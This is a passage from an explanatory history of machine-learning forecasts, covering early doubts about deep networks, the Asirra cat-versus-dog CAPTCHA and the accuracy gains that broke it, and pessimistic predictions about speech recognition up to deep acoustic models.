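Researchers in the 1960s knew about this remedy, as Olazaran Rodriguez (1991) explains in *Historical sociology of neural network research*, which draws on interviews with many of them. But they lacked a good way to train the units in between. Some also doubted that the tests mattered. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, pointed out that people can't see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots either.

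### A judgement about many layers

The theorems are still true, but they don't cover networks with several layers of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert offered only an opinion on these, near the end of the book. They saw no reason to suppose that the perceptron's virtues would carry over to "the many-layered version", and thought it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They added that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem, or a deep reason why none existed.

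O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls Minsky and Papert's judgement "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". That seems too harsh, since they labelled it as intuition and invited others to refute it. But it was wrong. Multilayer networks trained by backpropagation were reading cheques in the 1990s, which refuted the judgement before AlexNet and without the convergence theorem.

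Minsky and Papert made the forecast more definite in material they added to *Perceptrons* in 1988, after backpropagation had revived the field. They maintained that little of significance had changed since 1969. They expected networks trained by gradient descent, which reduces error in small steps calculated with backpropagation, to fail at larger scale, partly because of local minima and slow convergence. AlexNet, which was trained by gradient descent, is a direct counterexample.

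The book's influence is also easy to overstate. According to Olazaran Rodriguez, the Stanford Research Institute group stopped working on neural networks when its funding ran out in 1966, and Bernard Widrow, another leading researcher, had moved on to antennas and telephone systems by the time the book appeared. But Minsky and Papert's arguments had already been circulating for years, and they were motivated partly by concern over research funding. Minsky recalled that by 1965 their rivals "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" although the existing ones didn't seem to be leading to progress.

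One of the book's general claims has held up better. Minsky and Papert wrote that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure". A convolutional network has such structure in its small, shared filters. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* used this design partly because Krizhevsky and colleagues thought that even ImageNet was too small to specify the task without prior knowledge.

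### Shrinking gradients, local minima and overfitting

Backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986, supplied the missing training procedure. It worked for many tasks, but results for networks with many layers were disappointing. Many researchers concluded that training a deep network from random weights was, as Krizhevsky and colleagues put it, "just too difficult".

The first was the **vanishing gradient**, which Sepp Hochreiter analysed in a student thesis in Munich in 1991. Many early networks passed each neuron's sum x through the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Its slope is σ(x) × (1 − σ(x)), which is largest at x = 0, where it equals 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Multiplied together over eight layers, as in backpropagation, the slopes alone contribute a factor of at most

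0.25⁸ = 1 / 65,536 ≈ 0.000015

At x = 3 the slope is about 0.045, and multiplying eight such slopes gives less than 0.00000000002. The product also includes the weights, and weights of about 4 could in principle offset slopes of 0.25. But large weights tend to push x away from zero, where the slope is much smaller. The layers nearest the image therefore hardly changed during training, and the later layers received nearly random features.

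**Local minima** were the second worry. If each setting of a network's weights is a position in a landscape, the network's error is the height at that position. Gradient descent always moves downhill, so it may end in a shallow valley even if a much deeper one exists elsewhere. Nobody could tell from a bad result whether the network was too small, the data were insufficient or the training had started in the wrong place.

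The third worry was **overfitting**. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through any ten points, including random ones, and may be useless for predicting an eleventh. AlexNet had about 48 parameters for every training photograph. Statistical theory supported the worry. It showed that the error on new examples was at most the training error plus a penalty that grew with the range of functions a model could fit. For large networks, the penalty was so big that this limit guaranteed nothing.

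There was early evidence against this last fear. In *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), Simard, Steinkraus and Platt of Microsoft trained a fully connected network with 800 hidden units on 50,000 images of handwritten digits. The network had more than 600,000 weights, over twelve for each image, yet it misclassified only 1.6 percent of new digits, even when trained without distorted copies of the images. This showed that the number of weights was a poor predictor of overfitting, though it did not prove that large networks would also have low error on cluttered photographs.

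### Why support vector machines looked safer

Support vector machines avoided the second problem entirely and seemed to reduce the third. For examples x_i with labels y_i of +1 or −1, training minimises

½ |w|² + C × Σ_i max(0, 1 − y_i (w·x_i + b))

The first term favours a wide gap between the classes, and the second penalises examples inside the gap or on the wrong side. The error surface is shaped like a single bowl, so every downhill path leads to the lowest error. Two laboratories using the same data, features and value of C would get essentially the same boundary. With a neural network, they also had to choose the number of layers, the learning rate and the random starting weights, and a poor choice could ruin the result.

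Theory also linked an SVM's expected error to its margin, the width of the gap between the classes, regardless of the number of weights. This reassured researchers who used Fisher vectors with tens of thousands of entries. But the guarantee applied only to the decision boundary and could not make up for poor features.

In *Deep Nets*, Yuille and Liu (2018) write that the second wave of neural networks declined when SVMs and related methods rose. They recall that it was sometimes hard to publish papers on neural networks, and complain that by 2018 it sometimes seemed hard to publish papers on anything else.

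### Rejected papers

Machine-learning researchers used to joke that putting "neural networks" in a paper's title was a good way to get it rejected. Simard and colleagues report that in 2000 the organisers of NIPS (now NeurIPS) pointed out that the term in a title was negatively correlated with acceptance, while "support vector machines" was positively correlated. This does not prove prejudice, since the neural-network papers may have been weaker on average, but researchers deciding what to work on had good reason to pay attention to the correlation either way.

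Simard and colleagues thought research had slowed because people believed training networks took "arcane black magic". They kept their own convolutional network simple, with two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and left out momentum, weight decay and other refinements because these had not helped in their tests. They enlarged the training set by warping each digit to imitate an unsteady hand.

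| Method | Distortion of the training digits | Error (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, earlier result | Shifts, rotations and similar | 0.6 |
| Convolutional network | Shifts, rotations and similar | 0.6 |
| Fully connected network | Elastic warping | 0.7 |
| Convolutional network | Elastic warping | 0.4 |

The 0.4 percent error rate was the best result known on this collection. It showed that a simple network trained from random weights could at least match an SVM nine years before AlexNet. The network may not have been the better classifier, since the SVM was trained without elastic warping.

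By 2011 attitudes toward neural networks in machine learning were softening. *Interesting Neural Network Papers at ICML 2011* (2011), a blog post, counted four neural network sessions at the conference and noted that researchers were using the "once disreputable" word "neural" again. But two of the results it picked out gave little support to deep training. One group had found that single-layer networks worked surprisingly well, and another that some convolutional designs with random weights came close to the best results. An informed reader could still have doubted that training many layers was worth the trouble.

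Vision conferences were slower to change. In 2012 LeCun wrote to the organisers of CVPR, the main American one, to withdraw a paper that had received very low scores. The paper used a convolutional network to label every part of a scene, and LeCun said it beat all published results on three standard datasets. LeCun was astonished that the reviewers had marked the paper down because the system learned all its features, and announced that the group would stop submitting to vision conferences. A machine-learning conference accepted the paper the same year.

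Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton retold the episode in 2017, in a prologue to their ImageNet paper. They say the conference rejected the submission because a neural network "provided no insight into how to design a vision system". Both accounts come from people on the same side of the dispute, and the accounts differ on whether the submission was rejected or withdrawn. If the prologue reports the objection correctly, the reviewers wanted to learn how vision works, and a lower error rate would not have satisfied them. Their objection would then have had nothing to do with whether networks could be trained.

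Self-interest may have played a part too. In slides for a workshop at the same conference a year later, LeCun (2013) called feature engineering the "bread-and-butter" of much of the vision community and said that this created some resistance. The slides also show that neural-network researchers had doubts about training from random weights. One recipe trains each layer in turn without labels, adds a classifier, and then trains the whole network on labelled examples. Hinton's group had popularised this method in 2006 because deep networks were hard to train, but by 2013 LeCun recommended it mainly for tasks with few labels.

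### How researchers overcame the shrinking gradient

Rectified linear units, which have a slope of 1 for every positive input, removed most of the problem. The starting weights also mattered. If a neuron has n inputs and its weights start with variance V, the variance of its weighted sum is n × V times the average squared input. When n × V is too small, the signal fades from layer to layer. A signal that halves at each of 20 layers ends at about a millionth of its original size.

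*Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (2010), by Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio, showed how to choose V, the variance of the initial weights, so that neither the signal nor the gradient shrinks or grows much. Rectified units set about half of their inputs to zero, so they need twice the variance, V = 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to each unit. The Microsoft team behind the 4.94 percent result on ImageNet derived this version in 2015 and used it to train a 30-layer network that made no progress under the earlier rule.

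AlexNet used neither rule. Krizhevsky and colleagues drew all the initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.01, which is less than the 2/n rule gives for any of the eight layers. They also started many of the biases at 1 so that the rectified units would receive positive inputs early in training. These settings were good enough to train a network of eight layers.

Adding layers could also make a network less accurate. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft compared plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet. The 34-layer network had a top-1 error of 28.5 percent, against 27.9 percent for the 18-layer one. It also did worse on its training images, so overfitting was not the cause. The researchers did not think vanishing gradients were the cause either, because they had kept the signals from becoming too small.

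Their remedy was the residual connection. A block of layers computes x + F(x) instead of F(x), so it only has to learn a correction to its input. The slope of the block is 1 + F′(x), and the 1 gives the learning signal a direct route back through any number of blocks. With these connections, the error of the 34-layer network fell to 25.0 percent, while that of the 18-layer network barely changed. People who thought very deep networks were hard to train were therefore right about plain ones, but they were wrong to expect the difficulty to last.

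### Saddle points and random labels

The fear of local minima came from picturing the error as a landscape with two dimensions, but a network has millions. At a flat point, the error may curve up or down in each direction, and the point is a minimum only if the error curves up in all of them. If up and down were equally likely and each direction were independent, a flat point in 100 dimensions would be a minimum about once in 10³⁰ cases. Nearly all the others would be saddle points, where the error can still be reduced by moving in some direction.

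The directions in a real network aren't independent coin tosses. Yann Dauphin and colleagues made a more careful argument from statistical physics in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014). In certain random landscapes, flat points with high error almost always have many downward directions, and the true minima have errors close to the lowest possible. They found the same pattern at flat points in small networks trained on shrunken images. These networks were far smaller than AlexNet, so this evidence was only suggestive. They also argued that saddle points can slow training badly, because the landscape around them is almost level.

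Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues then tested memorisation directly in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017). They gave the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 random labels, so a picture of a frog might be labelled a truck. A network with about 1.6 million weights still learned every label. Because the labels were random, it could do no better than guessing on new images. When they trained the same network on the correct labels, without weight decay or altered copies of the images, it again fitted the training set perfectly, but it also classified about 86 percent of new images correctly.

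This result counts against two of the old worries. Gradient descent reached zero training error even on a meaningless task, so bad local minima did not stop it. The network also had enough capacity to memorise its training set, yet it generalised well when trained on real labels, so capacity alone can't determine whether a network overfits. Dropout and altered training images do help, and AlexNet relied on both, but Zhang and colleagues showed that a network can generalise without them.

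### What theory still does not explain

Zhang and colleagues ruled out one explanation but did not supply another. Andrew Gordon Wilson offers one in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), arguing that a model flexible enough to fit anything can still generalise if it prefers simple solutions among those that fit the data. Some older bounds already allow for this, because their penalty depends on how far the trained network can be compressed, not on how many weights it has. Memorising 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, and compression cannot reduce that number, but a network that has found real regularities may need far fewer.

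Such bounds apply to a network after training. They don't explain why gradient descent arrives at a compressible solution, or which features the network will learn along the way. Wilson considers feature learning one of the ways deep networks do differ from other models.

The training process is also only partly understood. If the error surface is a simple bowl with curvature h, each step of gradient descent with learning rate ε multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − εh. The distance shrinks only if h is below 2/ε. Above that limit, each step overshoots the bottom and ends farther from it. In real networks, the curvature often rises to this limit and hovers around it, yet the error keeps falling in the long run. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2025), by Jeremy Cohen, Alex Damian and colleagues, derives equations for the smoothed path of such a network,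 and they predicted it accurately in experiments. The derivation is informal and covers training in which every step uses the whole training set. AlexNet, like most networks, was trained on small batches, for which there is still no comparable theory.

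## Telling cats from dogs: a forecast of 2007

The doubts about data and deep networks were mostly general attitudes rather than predictions of a specific score. In 2007, researchers at Microsoft published a forecast that included a score for one task, telling photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. How well machines could do this mattered to them because they were building a security test on it.

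The test was a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep automated programs from doing things like signing up for free e-mail accounts. Most CAPTCHAs of the time showed distorted letters, which programs were getting better at reading. *Asirra* (Elson, Douceur and colleagues, 2007) proposed showing users 12 photographs of cats and dogs instead and asking them to pick out the cats. In its user studies, people could do this 99.6 percent of the time in under 30 seconds.

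The photographs came from Petfinder, a website that finds homes for shelter animals. Petfinder gave Microsoft access to about three million pictures, which shelter volunteers had already labelled, in return for an "adopt me" link beneath each one. That was more than twice as many as the ImageNet contest later supplied for training, though in two categories instead of 1,000. Microsoft kept most of the collection secret because anyone who had the labels could look up the answers.

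### The forecast and its evidence

Elson and colleagues wrote that accuracy above 60 percent would be difficult without a significant advance in the state of the art. Sixty percent is only ten points better than guessing, because half the pictures show cats.

Part of their evidence was a colour-based classifier that labelled 56.9 percent of the photographs correctly. They had also asked computer vision experts, in what Kaggle, a company that runs machine-learning contests, later called "an informal poll". Kaggle's account, reproduced on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models, doesn't give the number of experts or the exact question.

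The experts had reasons to be cautious. The photographs vary widely in background, angle, pose and lighting. Cats and dogs also bend into many shapes and have much the same parts. The best-known detectors of the period did badly on both animals. *Cats and Dogs*, by Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues, reports that even on PASCAL VOC 2011, four years after the forecast, the deformable part model had an average precision of 54 percent on bicycles but only 31.7 percent on cats and 22.1 percent on dogs.

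A modest accuracy on single photographs becomes a tiny chance of passing the whole test. If a program labels each photograph correctly with probability p, it gets all 12 right with probability

p × p × … × p = p¹²

A program that guesses has a 0.5¹² chance, or 1 in 4,096, of labeling all 12 photographs correctly. A program that is right 60 percent of the time has a 0.6¹² ≈ 0.0022 chance, or about 1 in 459, which matches the 0.2 percent that Elson and colleagues estimated for an attack by machine vision. The formula holds even if some photographs are much harder than others, provided that the test draws all 12 at random.

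Their headline figure was much lower. Barring "a major advance in machine vision", they expected computers to have no better than a 1 in 54,000 chance. The difference probably comes from an extra rule. *Counteracting Random Guess Attacks Against Human Interactive Proofs with Token Buckets* (Elson, Howell and Douceur, 2009), a patent application that they filed in September 2007, describes a system that counts failed attempts. After too many failures, a user who answers correctly must do so again within the next few attempts (five in the application's example). A program that passes a single test with a small probability q then succeeds about once in 1/(5q²) attempts, because it needs one correct answer (probability q) and another among the next five (about 5q). For pure guessing, this gives the application's figure of 1 in 3.4 million.

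The same calculation for a 60 percent classifier gives 1 in 42,000, or 1 in 53,000 with a limit of four attempts. The published 1 in 54,000 therefore looks like the result of a similar calculation with slightly different settings. That figure still depends entirely on the classifier's 60 percent accuracy, and squaring the chance of passing, as the rule does, magnifies any error in it.

Elson and colleagues wrote in the patent application that computers' success rates at telling cats from dogs would rise as machine vision improved. A Microsoft blogger made a similar qualification in *A new Human-Interactive-Proof from Microsoft Research* (Microsoft, 2007), writing that people are good at recognising visual patterns and computers are not "(for now)". Another, in Microsoft's *Can you tell a cat from a dog?*, called the task "all but impossible" for a computer without adding that this might change.

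### A classifier built from colours and textures

The forecast held for about five months. On 24 March 2008 Philippe Golle, a researcher at the Palo Alto Research Center, submitted *Machine Learning Attacks Against the ASIRRA CAPTCHA* (Golle, 2008), which describes a program that told cats from dogs correctly 82.7 percent of the time. The program used support vector machines (SVMs) on hand-designed measurements of colour and texture.

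Golle first needed labelled examples. Microsoft kept its labels secret, so this meant sorting 13,000 photographs by hand, according to Yu and Yan's *Security Design in Human Computation Games*. The best result used 10,000 of these photographs, with 8,000 for training and 2,000 for testing.

The program took simple measurements of colour and texture. For colour, it laid a coarse grid over the photograph, divided the possible colours into several hundred ranges, and recorded whether each grid cell contained any pixel in each range. An SVM using only these yes-or-no answers was right about 77 percent of the time. For texture, the program used tiles five pixels square, cut from the photographs, and measured how closely each one matched a new picture at the place where it fitted best. A tile of short, coarse fur might match one animal well and another badly. Golle combined SVMs trained on the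 two kinds of measurement to reach 82.7 percent.

The formula above gives 0.827¹², or about 10 percent. Golle gives 10.3 percent, probably from an accuracy with more decimal places, and contrasts it with the earlier estimate of 0.2 percent. The forecast for one photograph was about 23 percentage points too low, which made the forecast for the whole test too low by a factor of nearly fifty.

This forecast is one of the easier ones to score because it named a task and a number, and its condition can be checked, although it had no date. Golle's program was not a major advance in machine vision, so the forecast was too pessimistic about methods that were already available. The program used SVMs, which had been in use since the 1990s, and colour and texture measurements that were cruder than SIFT. It contained no neural network, and AlexNet was still more than four years away.

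Yu and Yan cited Golle's experiment but still wrote that nobody could automate the labelling of such photographs, because computer vision did not work well on cats and dogs. This was fair for their purpose, because they wanted labels accurate enough to train and test other programs, and a classifier with 82.7 percent accuracy mislabels more than one in six photographs.

### Why the experts guessed so low

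Few people had tried this task with many examples. In the usual test on Caltech-101, a program learned each category from 15 to 30 photographs. Golle's program had about 4,000 of each animal. An expert in 2007 could judge from experience how well SVMs worked with a few dozen pictures, but would have had to guess how well they would work with thousands.

There is some evidence that an ordinary vision system of the period would have passed 60 percent easily. In 2012 Parkhi and colleagues tested a bag of visual words, a system whose main parts had been available since 2004, on their own collection of pet photographs. With 3,680 training pictures, it correctly told cats from dogs 82.6 percent of the time, almost the same as Golle's score. Their photographs were easier than Petfinder's because the team had removed badly lit ones and ones where the animal was off centre, but that is unlikely to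 account for the whole 22-point margin over 60 percent.

The experts may also have had a harder problem in mind. To find a cat in a PASCAL photograph, a detector has to distinguish it from sofas, people and everything else in the scene, and draw a box around it. Every Asirra photograph showed either a cat or a dog, so a program could use any difference between the two sets of pictures. Golle's colour measurements covered the whole photograph, including the background. If shelters tended to photograph cats indoors and dogs on grass, the program could have used that difference without recognising either animal. How much it did so is unknown, but people who think of the task as "recognising a cat" tend to overlook such shortcuts.

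The 56.9 percent accuracy came from a first attempt with one simple classifier, so it was weak evidence of how well anyone could do. Yet Elson and colleagues predicted difficulty only three points higher. They were also better placed than anyone to test that forecast, since they had access to some three million labelled photographs, and 8,000 turned out to be enough to refute it.

### From 83 to 99 percent

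The next large gain also came from hand-designed features. Parkhi and colleagues trained one deformable part model to find cats' faces and another for dogs' faces. Each model has a HOG template for the whole face and eight smaller, movable ones for its parts. The program takes each model's strongest response anywhere in the photograph, and a linear SVM classifies the animal as a cat or dog from those two numbers alone.

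The Oxford group's method was right 92.9 percent of the time on 24,990 Asirra photographs that Microsoft had released for research. The group had trained its detectors without any Asirra pictures, using its own collection instead. That collection had fewer than half as many training photographs as Golle used, but people had drawn a box around each animal's head. Golle's improvement owed much to the number of labelled photographs, while the Oxford group's came from a better model and more detailed labels. Zhu and colleagues found much the same with human faces in the same year.

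On 25 September 2013, a year after AlexNet's win, Kaggle opened a public contest on Asirra photographs. *Kaggle Contest Aims to Separate Cats from Dogs* (Lopez, 2013) reports that the organisers wanted to "benchmark the latest computer vision and deep learning approaches". Contestants received 25,000 labelled pictures and had to classify another 12,500. Within about two weeks somebody had scored 96.7 percent, while the next best entry stood at 85.7. Lopez wrote that the gap raised questions about the leader's methods, and one forum member had already dismissed the contest as an exercise in catching cheats. The worry was reasonable, since a person could have labelled the test pictures by eye, but it turned out that a program could easily reach that score without cheating.

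Pierre Sermanet, a former student of Yann LeCun's, had won with 98.9 percent accuracy when the contest closed in February 2014, according to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Wins Dogs vs Cats competition on Kaggle* (2014). That is about 140 mistakes in 12,500 photographs. He used OverFeat, the convolutional network that Razavian and colleagues used for their transfer experiments. *OverFeat* (Sermanet, 2014) reports that the network had also won the 2013 ImageNet task of locating objects. The second-place entry seemed to use DeCAF, the Berkeley copy of AlexNet, according to KDnuggets.

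The two leading entries very probably started from the public versions of these networks, which were already trained on ImageNet. ImageNet was unusually good preparation for this contest because its 1,000 categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog and several kinds of cat. A network that can tell breeds of terrier apart has already learned much of what it needs to tell terriers from cats.

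A later tutorial shows how little work remained once such features existed. In Microsoft's *22 Minutes to 2nd Place in a Kaggle Competition*, extracting a deep network's features from the 25,000 labelled photographs took just under 23 minutes, and training a simple classifier on three quarters of the photographs took 36 seconds. The classifier was right on 98.9 percent of the remaining quarter. The contest used a different test set, so the second place in the title is only approximate.

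| Classifier | Photographs labelled correctly (percent) | Chance of labelling all 12 correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 1 in 4,096 |
| Colour classifier, 2007 | 56.9 | 0.1 percent |
| Level the experts thought hard to exceed | 60 | 0.2 percent |
| Golle, colour and texture, 2008 | 82.7 | 10 percent |
| Parkhi and colleagues, face detectors, 2012 | 92.9 | 41 percent |
| Sermanet, convolutional network, 2014 | 98.9 | 88 percent |

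Hand-designed features account for nearly 33 of the 39 points between the forecast and the final score. Learned features look more important when measured by errors, which they cut from 7.1 percent to 1.1. Some of that reduction probably came from the training pictures, because Sermanet could train on Asirra photographs and the Oxford detectors had not. On Oxford's own test photographs, which came from the same sources as its training set, the face detectors scored 94.2 percent, and adding visual words for the fur raised this to about 95. A hand-designed system that used both faces and fur and was trained on Asirra photographs might therefore have made about 5 mistakes in 100 photographs, compared with about one for the convolutional network.

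## Speech recognition: a stalled error rate and what moved it

Experts also made pessimistic forecasts about speech recognition, and some of these are easier to check than most forecasts about vision because the field has a long record of error rates. Three published judgements, from 1969, 1995 and 2010, described the field as far from its goal or stuck. All three authors thought a machine would have to understand language before it could transcribe it well.

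### John Pierce's letter of 1969

In 1969 the journal of the Acoustical Society of America published "Whither Speech Recognition?", a letter by John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories. Pierce had supervised the team that developed the transistor and chaired the committee whose 1966 report ended most American funding for machine translation. The letter's abstract, reproduced in IEEE's *Speech Recognition* (2021), says that "general-purpose speech recognition seems far away". Bell Labs had built a machine in 1952 that recognised single digits from one speaker. By 1969 the best recognisers got about 95 percent of words right, but only with small vocabularies and few speakers.

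Pierce's main evidence, as Furui (2015) summarises it in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, was that listeners hear little of what others say and fill in the rest from memory. On a noisy train, a native speaker of English can follow a conversation that a fluent foreign speaker can't. Pierce concluded that "a general phonetic typewriter is simply impossible" unless the machine had a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language.

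He also attacked the way researchers worked, comparing them to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers" (quoted in Liberman (2010), *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of a leading speech researcher). He called their work "an experience, not an experiment" because they built elaborate systems that failed in obscure ways, and nobody learned anything from them.

According to Liberman, this letter and the translation report halted most American research in the two fields. Furui adds that Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition work for several years. But other organisations soon started large projects. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched a speech understanding programme in 1971, and IBM set up a group the next year. Jelinek (2009) recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* that IBM did so because it worried that customers might one day have all the computing power they needed, and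 speech recognition was likely to use a lot of it.

Many who kept working on speech recognition shared Pierce's assumption about knowledge. Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014), in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, write that in the early 1970s researchers expected to need breakthroughs in artificial intelligence to use grammar and meaning. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM mostly avoided the problem by modeling sounds with hidden Markov models (HMMs) and language with counts of three-word sequences. By the mid-1980s the group was aiming to transcribe business letters with a 5,000-word vocabulary, although users had to pause between words and train the system on their own voices.

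Liberman thinks Jelinek's approach also answered the complaint about method. Researchers tested algorithms on the same recordings and scored them by a measure fixed in advance, which made it hard to pass off an impressive demonstration as progress. In 1986 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began running its speech programme this way. The ImageNet contest later tested image recognition in the same way.

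In 1997 Dragon Systems released NaturallySpeaking, which typed continuous dictation with a very large vocabulary. It had nothing like a native speaker's intelligence, so Pierce had been wrong about dictation. But it worked best with a close microphone and a voice it had adapted to. Machines were still far from being able to transcribe ordinary conversation, so by the end of the 1990s they had not disproved Pierce's claim about a *general* typewriter.

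### Levinson's call for a revolution

At a 1993 colloquium of the US National Academy of Sciences, Stephen Levinson of Bell Labs asked the main speakers, John Makhoul and Jelinek, how their best speech recognition systems compared with people. They and much of the audience replied that machines made only about ten times as many errors. They also expected systems with human-like performance to closely resemble the existing ones.

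Levinson (1995), in *Speech Recognition Technology*, disagreed on both points. He compared the statistical systems to Ptolemy's astronomy, which kept the Earth at the centre and added circles upon circles to predict the planets' positions. For a time it predicted them better than the correct theory did. Newton instead derived the positions from the forces that moved the planets. Levinson wanted speech researchers to make a similar change by working out what a speaker meant, after which the words would "fall out". He thought small improvements were highly unlikely to produce machines that could take part in ordinary conversation, and he compared relying on them to climbing a tree to reach the moon, an analogy he took from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus.

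Levinson predicted that progress would be "painfully slow" at first, but that a true scientific revolution would put human-level recognition everywhere in 40 to 50 years. Counting from the colloquium, that is between 2033 and 2043. He allowed that the majority might be right, but thought it unwise to stake the whole field on it.

### Ten times as many errors

In *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (1997), Richard Lippmann of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared the lowest published error rates of machines and humans on six collections of speech. The table gives some of the results.

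| Speech | Machine error (percent) | Human error (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Strings of digits (share of strings with an error) | 0.72 | 0.009 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 5 | 1.6 |
| Sentences querying a naval database | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| Business news read aloud, good microphone | 6.6 | 0.4 |
| Business news read aloud, cheap microphone | 24 | 0.8 |
| *Wall Street Journal* sentences with loud car noise | 12.8 | 1 |
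| Telephone conversations (Switchboard) | 43 | 4 |

The often-quoted factor of ten is a rough summary, since the ratios run from about 3 to 80. The human and machine figures also aren't quite comparable. Some of the human figures come from a majority vote of three listeners, which can halve the error, and the naval figure comes from one person who missed three words out of 2,561. For the machine figures, Lippmann picked the best machine for each collection, and no single machine could have achieved all of these scores.

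Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls between strangers on set topics, was the hardest test for speech recognisers. In one experiment on similar calls, speakers talked freely and later read out transcripts of what they had said. The recogniser's word error rate (WER) was 52.6 percent on the conversations and 28.8 percent on the readings. Since the words were the same, much of the difficulty came from how people pronounce words in casual speech.

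Lippmann also found evidence against Pierce's account of human hearing. Listeners got only 2 percent of the inserted words wrong in sentences such as "The cuff golf told the hold dive", where meaning doesn't help them guess the next word. A good recogniser that had to treat all 1,000 words in its vocabulary as equally likely had an error rate of 17 percent. People evidently hear the sounds themselves very well, at least when the speech is clear and the room is quiet.

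Context mattered more in real conversation. In another test, a program searched Switchboard calls for 20 keywords and missed 31.1 percent of their occurrences, averaged over settings that gave 1 to 10 false alarms per keyword per hour. When people removed the false alarms, hearing little more than the word itself, the miss rate fell to 12.8 percent. With two seconds of speech on either side, it fell to 7.4 percent, close to the lowest figure possible in the experiment. So Pierce was partly right, but most of the improvement came without any real context.

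Lippmann concluded from results like these that researchers should improve their modelling of the sounds themselves and their handling of noise and casual speech. The next large gain came from modelling the sounds better, not from starting with meaning as Levinson had wanted.

### "Rest in Peas"

In May 2010 the writer Robert Fortner declared speech recognition dead in *Rest in Peas* (Fortner, 2010), arguing that its accuracy "flat-lined in 2001, before reaching human levels". His main evidence was a graph of official test results from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which accuracy on conversations levelled off at about 80 percent, compared with up to 98 percent for people.

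*Rest in Peas* offered other evidence that the problem was fundamental. Computers had become much faster, and the text available for language models had grown from about a million words in the 1980s to a trillion in 2006, yet accuracy had not improved. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found no change when they checked again in 2006. DARPA had shifted its money elsewhere. Programs that analysed grammar were also stuck at about 80 percent, and in 2005 Microsoft had shelved MindNet, a project to extract word meanings from dictionaries. The essay concluded that "the approach of the last two decades has hit a dead end" and that computers would need artificial intelligence before they could recognise speech properly.

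The replies came quickly, and several were from people who sold speech software. Roberto Pieraccini, the chief technology officer of SpeechCycle, said in Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* that funding had shifted after the attacks of September 2001 but had not ended, and that DARPA was paying for a large project to interpret speech and text in several languages. He also thought a single accuracy figure meant little without a defined task, since tuned systems exceeded 90 percent on narrow tasks. Jeff Foley of Nuance, which by then owned Dragon, made the same point in a comment that kmaclean (2010) reposted on a speech-software forum as *Rest in Peas*. Foley wrote that dictating to a program that knows one's voice is a different task from transcribing a conversation.

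Others challenged the evidence. A reader of Econlib (2010) pointed out that the Switchboard curve looked flat after 2001 partly because it ended in 2002, and that a second curve for conversations showed improvement until 2004. A commenter on *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?* reported that language researchers put the accuracy of good grammar programs at 88 to 95 percent. Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn't Dead* conceded that dictation on desktop computers was fading but noted that speech recognition was moving to mobile phones.

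These corrections were fair, but none showed that machines were close to transcribing conversations as well as people. Pieraccini came closest to predicting what happened next when he remarked that "some smart kid from a university somewhere" would find "a smarter recipe". By then, two doctoral students in Toronto had already published the first results from such a recipe.

### A deep network in place of the Gaussian mixtures

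The new method kept the HMM and replaced only the Gaussian mixtures, which had estimated how likely each slice of sound was in each state.

Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, explain why the mixtures were a poor fit. If data points lie close to the surface of a sphere, a formula can describe that surface with a few numbers, but a mixture needs a great many clouds to cover it. Speech may have a similarly simple structure, because a speaker produces it by moving a few parts of the mouth and throat. A neural network can learn such a curved surface more efficiently, and it can take in several neighbouring slices at once.

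The procedure has five steps.

1. Engineers train an ordinary recogniser with Gaussian mixtures.
2. That recogniser receives recordings together with their transcripts and works out which HMM state most likely produced each slice. This labels every slice without any human effort beyond the transcripts.
3. A deep network learns to predict the label from the slice and its neighbours, typically 11 slices in all.
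4. For new speech, the network outputs a probability for every state.
5. The recogniser converts these probabilities and searches for the best word sequence as before.

There are thousands of states because a sound depends on its neighbours, so the "a" in "cat" differs from the "a" in "man". About 50 basic sounds give 50³ = 125,000 combinations of a sound with its two neighbours, so engineers merge similar ones. IBM had introduced this technique decades earlier, and the networks used it too.

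The conversion in step 5 is needed because the network answers the opposite question from the one the HMM asks. The network gives P(s | x), the probability of state s given the slices x, while the HMM needs P(x | s). Bayes' rule connects them:

P(x | s) = P(s | x) × P(x) / P(s)

P(x) is the same for every candidate sentence, so the recogniser can ignore it and divide the network's output by P(s), the share of training slices with that label. Suppose the network gives one state a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, but the first accounts for 4 percent of all slices and the second for 1 percent. The scores are 0.6 / 0.04 = 15 and 0.3 / 0.01 = 30, so the second state fits the sound better, and the first had the higher probability only because it is more common.

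Before training on the labels, the Toronto group pre-trained the network one layer at a time. The program feeds in a real example v, switches each hidden unit h on or off with a probability that depends on its weighted sum, reconstructs the input from the hidden units, and computes the hidden units again. It then changes each weight by

Δw = ε × (v h for the real example − v h for the reconstruction)

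where ε is the learning rate. This makes patterns that occur in real speech more likely under the model. The output of one layer becomes the training data for the next.

### From three hours of speech to thousands

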